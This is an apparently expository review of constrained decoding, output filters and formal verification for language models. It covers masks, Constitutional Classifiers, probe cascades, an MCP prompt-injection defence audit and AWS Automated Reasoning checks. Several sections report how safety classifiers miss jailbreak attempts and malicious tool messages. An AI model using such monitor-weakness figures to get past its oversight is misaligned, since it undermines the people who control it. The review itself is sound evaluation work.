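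In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) attribute a large loss of accuracy to the mask. They tested six models on 500 competition mathematics problems under three conditions: a plain prompt, a prompt that described a JSON format, and the same JSON prompt plus a mask. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% with the plain prompt, 71.2% with the JSON prompt and 43.6% with the mask added. Across the six models, describing the format lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points.

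They attribute this to the mask often forcing tokens the model considers unlikely. If a model would normally begin with "Ok" but the mask requires an opening brace, every later token depends on that unusual start. In one example, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format that has room only for the answer. The masked model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, while x is 14.

To fix this, they let the model write a free draft first, then apply the mask in a second pass with the draft in context. Compared with masking alone, this raised the GSM8K score of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0% and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 86.4% to 95.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the second pass added about 13% to the running time on the competition problems.

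The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In their three-way comparison, Reddy and colleagues counted an unmasked answer as correct even if it ignored the requested format. The model could also reason in ordinary prose without the mask, whereas the mask forced it to reason in JSON from the first token. Nguyen and colleagues' proof keeps the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where the mask changes the reasoning. They also found that free reasoning followed by a masked answer usually beat reasoning inside JSON. Both sets of results support leaving the reasoning unmasked.

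Two of Reddy and colleagues' smaller tests are harder to reconcile with the proof. In one, a reasoning model fell from 63.2% to 51.2% when the mask applied only to its final answer, while drafting scored 62.6%. But the drafting method used a different model for its second pass, so the masked and drafted results aren't directly comparable. In the other, GSM8K answers had to be integers instead of text, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 49.4% to 45.9%. This drop doesn't contradict the proof, because the requirement also changed the form of a correct answer, from "18" in quotation marks to a bare 18.

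Masking doesn't always produce a complete object either. In Reddy and colleagues' timing tests, between 90.8% and 98.0% of the masked outputs met the format. The rest probably hit the length limit, since a mask can keep an unfinished object valid so far but can't make the model finish it.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried using masking to prohibit content. They asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only ten other words, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B still conveyed the right judgement for 85.8% of the reviews, compared with 94.6% without a mask. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for content filtering because the model stays useful when certain words are banned. However, the models could still express the banned labels' meaning in other words, which is a weakness of filtering with a word list.

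### Enforcing rules on programs

A regular expression can't describe a rule such as "this program never divides by zero". The principle of masking still applies, but at each step the software has to decide whether any continuation of the program could obey the rule.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the small task of writing a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written "1+2". The paper's tool, also called ChopChop, blocks a second plus sign because it would end the number at 2, which is even. It allows another "2" because the text could still become "1+221". There are infinitely many continuations, so ChopChop represents them as a finite structure with loops, removes the parts that break the rule and checks whether anything is left.

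They tested the tool on 72 programming tasks in TypeScript, a language that checks whether each value has the right type. Three models attempted each task at five levels of randomness, which makes 360 programs per model:

| Model | Compiled without constraints | Compiled with ChopChop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7b | 214 | 274 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 308 | 339 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 259 | 319 |

The test checked only whether the programs compiled, so the gains don't show that more programs worked correctly. An earlier tool built only for type rules did better, with 337, 351 and 347, because it covers more of the language. Across all its experiments, ChopChop's checks added an average of 49 to 564 milliseconds per token. CodeLlama-13B takes about 81 milliseconds per token without constraints.

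ChopChop can also leave a model stuck. In one program from a run without type rules, the model declared a value as constant and later tried to change it. ChopChop would block the change but not the earlier declaration, which was legal when the model wrote it. Nagy and colleagues report that models in this position often write legal but useless blank lines, comments or deeply nested arithmetic.

*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) presents AGDecode, which uses a logic solver of the kind that verifiers use to check C programs as a model writes them. It checks for division by zero, use of uninitialised variables and use of pointers that may be null (point to nothing). In one example, the program first checks that a pointer `arr` isn't null. If an engineer deletes that check, AGDecode rejects the opening bracket when the model later begins to write `arr[`.

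The solver had five seconds for each check. In tests with CodeLlama-13B on 77 tasks, between 21.7% and 25.4% of the checks timed out. When a check times out, AGDecode can either block the token, which is sound but may reject good programs, or accept it, in which case a later check may cover it. The experiments used the second setting, so some tokens entered the programs unverified. Many timeouts came in the middle of an expression, where a single letter could begin countless formulas. Checks on complete statements were often easy, so Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the end of each statement.

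AGDecode also could not replace earlier tokens, so the model almost never recovered after writing `*arr` without a null check. Maghera and colleagues report the solver's running times and individual examples, but not how many of the 77 programs were finished and verified, so the experiment shows that the method can work without showing how often.

### A value where there should be none

All these methods can hide errors, because a model that must produce a value in range does so even when no value is right, and the result looks like any other output. If a broken sensor drives the pipe model to an absurd setting, the sigmoid outputs 20 bar. If a language model is about to write 130, the mask can turn it into 13. In both cases, an ordinary range check on the original number would have raised an alarm.

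LASER is a fine-tuned language model that predicts how long a cloud computing job will run and how much processing power, memory and disk space it will need. LASER writes each number in scientific notation, so 886 seconds becomes 8.86e+02. A mask allows only digits, the decimal point, "e" and signs where a number belongs. The software fills in the fixed parts of the output, such as field names, without running the model. This cut the time per prediction by 30% to 36%.

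The mask controls the form of the number but not its size, and one wrong digit in the exponent can change the size enormously. For example, 8.86e+02 seconds is about 15 minutes, 8.86e+05 is about ten days, and 8.86e+12 is about 280,000 years. Yin and colleagues noticed that such errors could produce values far beyond any in the training data, so they clip each prediction to the range seen in training.

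Clipping limits the size of an error but also hides it. A prediction of 280,000 years is obviously a fault, and a scheduler could set the job aside or refer it to a person. After clipping, the scheduler receives the longest running time in the training data, which looks like a correct prediction for an unusually long job. Clipping also prevents LASER from predicting a longer running time than any in its training data, even when that prediction would be right. Recording the number before clipping would keep such errors detectable with almost no overhead.

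Another remedy is to let the model decline to answer. For the range 0 to 120, the pattern becomes `[0-9]|[1-9][0-9]|1[01][0-9]|120|none`, and a JSON schema can allow either an integer or `null`. This also fits Nguyen and colleagues' proof, which requires the mask to allow the correct answer. If a question has no answer, a mask that allows only numbers makes every reply wrong. Their four-letter limit would have the same effect on a puzzle that listed only three names.

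A "no answer" value helps only if the model outputs it before writing a digit. Once the model has written "1", the pattern no longer allows "none", so a model that would have written 130 still outputs 13. Letting the model reason freely before the masked answer can reveal the problem in time. A draft also records the original number, so software can compare it with the final answer and raise an alarm if the draft has 130 and the answer has 13.

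That comparison would raise some false alarms, because the second pass also makes copying errors. In Reddy and colleagues' tests on four models, a correct draft led to a correct final answer in only 73% to 84% of cases. For numeric models, the equivalent of "none" is a second output that estimates whether the first can be trusted. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system discards the number. That estimate can be wrong too, and the pipe still needs a setting when the number is discarded.

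## Measured error rates of semantic filters

A filter for the operator's notes applies a rule about meaning, so nobody can prove it correct the way a verifier proves that 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 20, and developers measure its errors instead. They collect outputs, label each one acceptable or unacceptable, run the filter on all of them and count its mistakes. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that the filter passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Both rates depend on the test set as well as the filter.

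### How each kind of filter reaches a verdict

A pattern filter gives a plain yes or no, so its developers can only change its error rates by editing the list.

An embedding filter compares the directions of two vectors v and w using their cosine similarity, which is v · w divided by the product of their lengths and equals 1 when they point the same way. Suppose the stored example of a bad note, "Open the hand valve fully", has the invented vector (0.8, 0.6). A new note, "Turn the manual valve all the way", has (0.6, 0.8), so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter flags the new note despite its different wording. It would also flag the harmless note "Keep the hand valve shut" if that note had the vector (0.96, 0.28), because the similarity would be 0.94. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, warn that an embedding can put sentences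 with different meanings close together.

A trained classifier also starts from a list of numbers that represents the text. In the simplest case, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and computes 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the same sigmoid that kept the pipe's setting in range, but here its value, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the text is unacceptable. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to write down what makes a note dangerous.

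A language model judge is the most flexible kind of filter because developers can change the written policy without retraining anything. Its accuracy depends on what it has to judge. *PLLuM* reports that Llama 3.1 70B agreed with human graders in 98.4% of cases on whether an answer wrongly provided harmful content, but only in 77.6% on factual accuracy and 63.2% on conciseness. Casadio and colleagues found that Vicuna-13b, a small chatbot from 2023, sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt when used as a filter.

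### Moving the threshold

A filter with a score needs a threshold, and no threshold is best for every purpose. The following figures are illustrative. A system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad, and its developers consider three thresholds for the same filter:

| Threshold | Share of bad outputs caught | False-alarm rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
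| Low | 99% | 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |

About 91% of the flags in the middle row are wrong, even though the filter catches 95% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags only 1% of the acceptable ones. There are 999 acceptable outputs for every bad one, so a 1% error rate on the acceptable outputs produces about ten false alarms for every bad output. If a tenth of all outputs were bad, the same filter at the same threshold would catch 95,000 bad outputs and raise 9,000 false alarms, so about 91% of its flags would be right.

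If a share p of outputs is bad and the filter has a catch rate R and a false-alarm rate F, the share of flags that are correct is pR / (pR + (1 − p)F). When p is 1 in 1,000 and R is 95%, F has to be about 0.095% for half the flags to be correct, which is roughly a tenth of the rate in the middle row.

The best row depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Casadio and colleagues argue that a filter meant to stop a chatbot from giving medical advice should err towards flagging, because a needless refusal is an inconvenience and a miss may do harm. For the pipe, 10,000 false alarms in a million notes might be tolerable if each flagged note is replaced by a standard sentence, but much less so if an engineer is called out at night for each one.

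Comparing two filters is fair only if one of the error rates is held equal, since otherwise a filter may appear better just because its threshold is lower. Holding a rate equal requires access to the filters' scores. François and colleagues point out that some commercial moderation services return only a verdict, so outsiders can't draw the full curve of misses against false alarms.

### Anthropic's classifiers

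Anthropic screens some of its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers. The developers write a "constitution" that sets out what is allowed and what isn't, and a language model generates synthetic training examples from it. The policy is therefore written in ordinary language, as it is for a judge, but the deployed filter is a trained classifier.

The original version used one classifier for prompts and one for outputs. According to *Exstill* (2026), which reviews such filters, the share of 10,000 synthetic attempts that obtained forbidden content fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The model itself refused the other 14% when no classifiers were used. If the 4.4% all come from the 86%, the classifiers missed about one in 20 of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

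Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which they reached in three steps:

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious failures found in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and output | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
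| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A serious failure here means a way to get detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions. Filters miss more when people try to get past them than on ordinary text, so these tests are a better guide to the worst case than a random sample. But the counts are so small that one more failure in the last row would have doubled its rate, and the apparent ranking of the last three systems could easily be chance. The evidence for the fall in cost is much stronger.

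The combined classifier reads the prompt and the output together because many outputs have no clear meaning alone. For example, "Yes, all the way" is harmless unless it answers "Should I open the hand valve?" The combined classifier used 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read every output.

A cascade reduces that overhead. A small classifier reads everything and sends on only what looks suspicious, and a more accurate one makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block anything. It must miss very little, though, since nothing it passes is checked again. In the third system, the small classifier sent on about 10% of the traffic. It used a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but because it read everything, it still accounted for 77% of the total. Overall compute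 fell by a factor of 5.4, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade, as Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of 3 to the updated second classifier alone.

The last system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe applies the weighted sum described above to numbers the language model has already computed while writing its answer, so the text doesn't have to go through a second model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

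Training such a probe raises a problem, because it has to score the text while the model is still writing, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two notes begin "Check the gauge, then" and only one of them goes on to dangerous advice. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although the opening is harmless in both. Cunningham and colleagues changed two things:

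- They weight each position in the text by the exponential of its score, so positions with low scores barely count. A bad exchange then needs a high score only where the harm appears, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty.
- They average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't stop the whole answer.

Each change reduced misses, and the two together reduced them most. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the probe missed harmful answers in about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 test exchanges. If some of those exchanges never produced a harmful answer, the miss rate among the harmful ones is higher.

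For the exchanges that the probe sends on, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed more closely, and combining them helped less.

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. *Exstill* gives the 0.05% as the share of harmless queries refused, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries, so at most 1 query in 2,000 was wrongly refused. Nobody labelled the traffic, so the number of mistaken refusals and the number of harmful queries that got through are both unknown.

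### Cascades at other companies

In Google's version, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe has two thresholds, and a prompted language model judges only the cases whose scores fall between them. The probe decides the rest. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model, which uses more compute than the probe, so developers can choose how much compute to use to reduce errors.

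OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a language model that reasons about a written policy. According to *Exstill*, it takes so much time and computing that smaller classifiers first choose what it should assess, and OpenAI sometimes runs it in the background to avoid delaying the answer. A background check can find a bad output after somebody has already read it, which might be too late for the pipe.

The error rates of a filter with more than two possible outcomes depend on how evaluators count those outcomes. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a filter that screens messages between language models and their tools. The filter can deny a message, let it pass or refer it for review. In a single run, it caught 94.77% of 3,479 malicious messages, with a false-alarm rate of 11.70%, if referrals count as flags. If only denials count, it caught 0.80%,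 or about 28 messages, with a false-alarm rate of 1.51%. A developer who quoted the 94.77% catch rate with the 1.51% false-alarm rate would overstate the filter's accuracy, because the two figures come from different ways of counting. The paper recommends publishing the number of items that ended in each outcome, which takes no extra work.

### PLLuM's output guard

The guard in *PLLuM* combines word lists and regular expressions with three classifiers, for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items, which the developers never used for training. The guard should block 1,000 of these items and allow the other 600.

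The published results show 94% accuracy in separate rows for "neutral prompts" and "adversarial prompts". The other figures in the two rows are almost exactly consistent with the rows being the allowed and disallowed items of a single test. If so, the guard wrongly blocked about 5% of the allowed items and let through about 8% of the disallowed ones.

In this test, 97% of the guard's flags were right, largely because most of the items the ethics board chose were bad. If only 1 output in 1,000 were bad, as in the illustration above, then in a million outputs the same guard would catch 920 bad ones and raise 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

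The developers also tested each classifier separately:

| Classifier | Training examples | Miss rate | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | about 683,000 | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Erotic content | about 23,500 | 14% | 88% |
| Verbal aggression | about 25,400 | 32% | 64% |

The classifier with by far the most training data did best, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to data. The aggression results also contain an error. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.76, but F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of correct flags, and 68% and 64% give 0.66.

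If a guard blocks whatever any of its filters flags, adding filters can only reduce misses, but their false alarms add up. Three filters that each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable outputs can together flag up to 3%. The developers evaluated the word lists only as part of the whole guard, so the results don't show whether the lists catch enough to justify their false alarms or how they compare with the classifiers. The developers also give no figures for delay or computing requirements.

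### New topics, languages and wordings

An error rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false-alarm rates on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. The rate was 1.50% on the chemistry part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% on the chemistry part of GPQA, whose questions are at postgraduate level. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions at the same level of protection against misuse. The paper therefore attributes the errors mainly to the classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry, and predicts that they will shrink as models improve. Filters that use little compute, such as probes, may benefit more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

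An average over all traffic can hide this. Suppose 1,000 of a million queries are difficult chemistry questions and a filter wrongly flags 26% of them. This adds 260 false alarms, or 0.026% of the traffic, so the overall rate would barely rise, but a chemist asking such questions would find about one in four blocked. A plant that buys a general-purpose filter for its operators' notes could have a similarly high rate of false alarms, since notes about pressure, valves and leaks are a tiny part of the text that such filters usually process.

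There is much less evidence about how filters perform across languages. François and colleagues list the shortage of multilingual safety benchmarks among the main gaps in the field, and without them nobody can say how much worse a filter gets when the language changes. *PLLuM* uses classifiers trained on Polish text for this reason. Its guard detects the language of each text and applies the matching filters, so a detection error could send a Polish text to filters built for English.

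Changes in wording are the hardest to test because the possible variations are endless. A user might ask a chatbot "Are you a robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or either question with a typo. A filter's test accuracy covers only the wordings in the test set, though a proof might cover more.

### Proving one verdict for a whole region

Casadio and colleagues created safeNLP, a benchmark that asks verifiers for such proofs. Its filters recognise two kinds of user question. One kind asks whether the chatbot is human, which some laws require it to answer truthfully, and the other asks for medical advice. A benchmark instance takes shape in four steps:

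1. Take a sentence of the relevant kind and generate variants of it, with typos, with changed words, and with whole sentences rephrased by a language model.
2. Turn the sentence and its variants into points with Sentence-BERT, an embedding model. Each point is a list of 30 numbers.
3. For each of the 30 numbers, find the smallest and largest value among these points. Together, these limits define a box.
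4. Ask a verifier to prove that a small classifier gives the right verdict at every point in the box.

The classifier has 128 ReLUs and two outputs, a score for "relevant question" and a score for "anything else". The property is that the difference between the two scores stays above 0 for every input in the box. This is a range constraint, so the methods used to prove limits on the pipe's pressure also work here.

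In two dimensions, three variants might lie at (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.25, 0.75). The box runs from 0.2 to 0.3 in one direction and from 0.6 to 0.75 in the other. A proof covers all three variants and everything between them, including any new wording that falls there. It also has to cover the corner (0.3, 0.75), where there may be no sentence, and a box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners.

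In the 2026 competition, safeNLP had 1,080 boxes with a limit of 20 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, proving the property for 418 (39%) and finding counterexamples in the other 662 (61%). A score of 100% on this benchmark therefore means that a tool reached an answer for every box, and for most boxes the answer was that the filter fails somewhere inside.

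The counterexamples were easy to find, and most of the difficulty was in the proofs. The simple baseline, SuperSimple, also found 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 boxes.

A counterexample in safeNLP is weaker evidence of a fault than one for the pipe, because the pipe's counterexample consists of readings that sensors could really produce. In safeNLP, the counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and the embedding model may not turn any sentence into that list, so users may be unable to trigger the classifier's error at that point.

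### How many real sentences a box contains

The same gap between points and sentences affects the proofs. Casadio and colleagues measured it by generating 11,209 new variants of the 989 medical questions in their training data and counting how many fell inside the boxes. They compared several ways of drawing the boxes, all with the same ordinarily trained classifier and the same verifier, ERAN:

| Boxes | Proved | New variants inside a box |
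|---|---|---|
| A cube 0.01 wide around each question | 97.86% | 10 (0.09%) |
| A cube 0.1 wide around each question | 5.00% | 3,194 (28.49%) |
| A box around each question's rephrasings | 50.09% | 3,222 (28.74%) |
| One large box around most of the questions | 0% | 4,162 (37.13%) |

The verifier can prove a high proportion of the small cubes, but they are almost useless because they contain only 10 of the 11,209 variants. Practically any change to a question, even a typo, moves it out of the proved region. Cubes ten times wider have 10³⁰ times the volume and contain far more variants, but the verifier can prove hardly any of these cubes.

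The boxes around rephrasings partly avoid this trade-off. They contain about as many variants as the wide cubes, but the verifier proved ten times as many of the boxes. Their shape follows the directions in which rewording moves a sentence, so they include less of the empty space where the classifier is likely to fail. Casadio and colleagues also rotate the axes before drawing each box, because points along a diagonal need a large box on the original axes but only a thin one if an axis follows the diagonal.

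Training the classifier on difficult points from inside these boxes raised the share of boxes proved by ERAN to 57%. On the same classifier and boxes, the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, proved 82%, and α,β-CROWN proved 88%. Many of ERAN's failures were therefore due to loose bounds, not a faulty classifier.

Only 28.74% of the new variants fell inside any of these boxes, proved or not, so at most that share has a guaranteed verdict, rather than 88%. The classifier may well get the other 71% right, but without a guarantee. The variants came from the same questions as the boxes and partly from the same rephrasing tool, so a question that a patient words from scratch would probably be less likely to fall inside one.

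For questions about whether a chatbot is human, about 48% of 144,500 new variants fell inside boxes drawn around word-level changes. The best verification result, reached after special training, was 45% of those boxes.

### Proved verdicts that are wrong

Even if a proof shows that every point in a box gets the same classification, that classification may be wrong for some sentences in the box. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, the original sentence is a question about whether the chatbot is human. A language model rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the box includes this sentence, a proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it.

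The error arises in the first two steps, when software generates the variants and places them in the embedding space. A verifier receives only the finished box, so it can't detect the error. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend having people check the variants and reporting how often sentences of the wrong kind end up in proved boxes.

The harm from such an error depends on which verdict the proof guarantees. If the filter is guaranteed to flag everything in the box, the worst outcome is a false alarm, but if it is guaranteed to pass everything, any dangerous sentence that lands there will get through. For the operator's notes, an engineer would therefore do better to verify regions around known dangerous advice than around known good advice.

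The proof in safeNLP also starts from the output of Sentence-BERT and does not cover the embedding model itself, which has 22 million parameters in the version that Casadio and colleagues used. If the developers switch to a newer embedding model, every sentence moves to a new point, and they have to redraw the boxes, retrain the classifier and rerun the proofs.

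## Experiments that turn text into checkable constraints

Casadio and colleagues turned sentences into points that a verifier could analyze, but the points didn't always match the sentences' meaning. A language model can instead translate text into variables and inequalities, which a solver can check exactly. Most errors then come from the translation.

### From a sentence to an inequality

Suppose a company's policy is that parental leave requires at least 12 months of service, and a chatbot tells an employee, "You've worked here for 9 months, so you can take leave." A language model translates both texts using a whole number, months, and a true-or-false value, leave:

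- The policy becomes the rule leave ⇒ months ≥ 12.
- The answer becomes a premise, months = 9, and a claim, leave = true.

An SMT solver then checks whether the claim can be true and whether it can be false, given the rule and the premise. The claim cannot be true, because leave would require months to be at least 12, but it can be false, because refusing leave after 9 months breaks no rule. The chatbot's answer therefore contradicts the policy.

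The direction of the implication is easy to get wrong. If the model had translated the policy as months ≥ 12 ⇒ leave, the rule would cover only people with at least 12 months of service, so the solver would not flag leave granted after 9 months.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this method as Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy document, and language models extract variables and rules from it. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a variable can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one of a fixed list of values, such as parental, medical or bereavement leave. Each variable also has a plain-language description, which affects the translation more than anything else. For example, the description of `tenureMonths` should include an instruction to convert "2 years" to 24.

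Most rules have an if-then form. The documentation's own example is

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`,

which makes full-time employees eligible after more than 12 months. This rule alone can't catch the chatbot's error, because it gives a condition that is enough for leave and not one that leave requires. The same gap affects an example in An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the research paper on the service. Its policy is "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave", and an answer granting leave after 3 months counts as invalid. A solver reaches that verdict only if the translation adds that nobody else gets leave.

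Suppose the company's policy has both rules, so that leave requires 12 months and full-time employees with 12 months always get it. The solver's two questions then lead to four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Example of an answer | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | yes | no | "You're full-time with 18 months' service, so you can take leave." | Deliver it and log the supporting rules |
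| Invalid | no | yes | "You have 9 months' service, so you can take leave." | Block or rewrite it |
| Satisfiable | yes | yes | "You have 18 months' service, so you can take leave." | Add the missing condition, ask the user, or deliver it with a caveat |
| Impossible | no | no | "You're both full-time and not full-time, so you can take leave." | Look for a contradiction in the text, then in the policy |

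There are three more verdicts for text that the solver can't assess:

- "Translation ambiguous" means that too few of the language models translating the text agreed. The application can ask the user to clarify, or the developer can improve the variable descriptions.
- "No translations" means that some or all of the text doesn't correspond to any variable. The developer can add variables, or filter out the text if it is off-topic.
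- "Too complex" means that the text or the policy exceeded the service's limits, so the developer has to shorten or split it.

An answer with several claims receives the worst verdict given to any of them. "Translation ambiguous" ranks lowest, below "impossible" and "invalid".

A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which the service may find valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The service returns verdicts but does not block answers, so an application that ignores an "invalid" verdict will still deliver the answer.

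### What the 99% measures

AWS launched the service in August 2025 with a post titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Its shorter notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Neither explains how AWS measured accuracy.

The closest published figure is the 99.4% "soundness" in the paper by An and colleagues. In November 2025, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) had reported 99.2% in the first version of the same paper. This soundness is a rate, unlike the soundness of a verifier, which allows no false proofs at all:

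soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved) / (all answers checked).

An and colleagues ran 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents through the service three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. The answer was correct in 1,131 of these and wrong in 558. The service approved 10 of the wrong answers, so 99.4% of all decisions avoided that error. But it approved only 169 of the correct answers, or 14.9%. Its overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was about 42%.

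A service that never approved anything would have 100% soundness, so soundness means little without the share of correct responses approved. An and colleagues acknowledge this and report both. The claim about "detecting correct responses" is harder to defend, because the service failed to confirm 85% of the correct responses in this test.

Of the 1,689 decisions, 5 (0.3%) ended in an error with no verdict. That figure understates how often the service reached no conclusion, because "translation ambiguous" and "no translations" count as verdicts. The results table combines them with every other kind of non-approval, so it doesn't show how many of the 962 unconfirmed correct answers never reached the solver. When the service used a single translation instead of requiring three to agree, it approved 317 correct answers, so the agreement requirement accounts for roughly 150 of the 962.

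The paper also compares the service with other methods:

| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Language model judge, three verdicts must agree | 32.4% | 5.4% | 98.2% | 52.9% |
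| LINC, an earlier translate-and-solve method | 6.6% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 37.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 86.3% | 21.1% | 93.0% | 83.8% |

The second and third rows are close on both error rates, so the solver has no clear advantage over a panel of judges at that level of strictness. The service's low rate of wrong approvals comes largely from requiring the translations to agree. Even in its strictest setting, 10 of its 179 approvals were wrong, about 1 in 18. The wrong answers in the test were made by mechanically editing correct ones, for instance by removing a condition, and real chatbots may make different mistakes.

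The solver does help when rules interact. In another example from the paper, a park charges seniors 40% less, but only 25% less if they pay partly with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar of value. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in low season, and the chatbot answers no. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both labeled this answer correct. They calculated a price of $35.75 and ruled out credits because of the smaller discount. The solver showed that the answer was wrong, because buying 15 credits brings the total down to $35.34.

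### Repairing the policy and the answer

People can correct the extracted rules before the service goes live. An and colleagues tried this with Ryanair's refund policy. One rule refused refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Another granted refunds to anyone denied boarding. The two rules contradict each other when a passenger is denied boarding on a flight that operated, so the service returned "impossible" for a correct answer. The policy document states the second rule in a different place, as an exception to the first, and the translation lost that connection.

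Several person-hours of such repairs raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut the number of wrong answers approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. The reviewers had used some of these tests while making the repairs, and only about a third were new, so the improvement on unseen questions may be smaller.

A chatbot can also use a verdict to revise its answer. When the verdict is "satisfiable", the solver supplies one situation where the claim is true and one where it is false, and the difference between them points to the missing condition. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service approved from 9% to 46%. The service graded the revised answers, so these figures don't show how many were correct.

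A better test used 14 benchmark questions that the source documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service had approved an answer to one question, while a panel of three judges had approved answers to nine. Checking an answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and each round of revision requires another check.

### When two models read the same clinical trial

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested whether a translation is right when two models translate a text independently and a verifier proves that the results match. It used 96 clinical trial documents, each of which sets out who may take part, with limits on numbers such as age and body mass index.

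One model turned the document into a formal rule, for example age ≥ 18 and age ≤ 65. The other model read the same document and wrote a program that decides whether a patient qualifies. It received the names and types of the rule's variables but not the rule's limits. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then tried to prove that the program and the rule give the same result for every patient. If the program used age > 18, the proof would fail, because the two differ for a patient aged exactly 18.

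| Model writing the rule | Model writing the program | Proof passed | Limits contradicted each other | One model left out limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

Even two copies of the same model disagreed on 41% of the documents, and the newest pair disagreed on 66%. In one document, one model wrote age ≥ 18 and the other wrote age < 18. Maji found that these reversals tend to occur with exclusion criteria, where the model has to turn "exclude patients under 18" into a requirement to be 18 or over.

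Longer rules led to more disagreement. With two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, the proof passed for 79% of documents with one to three limits but for only 2 of the 13 documents with eight or more. This is partly because every limit must match. If each limit independently had a 90% chance of matching, all eight would match only 43% of the time.

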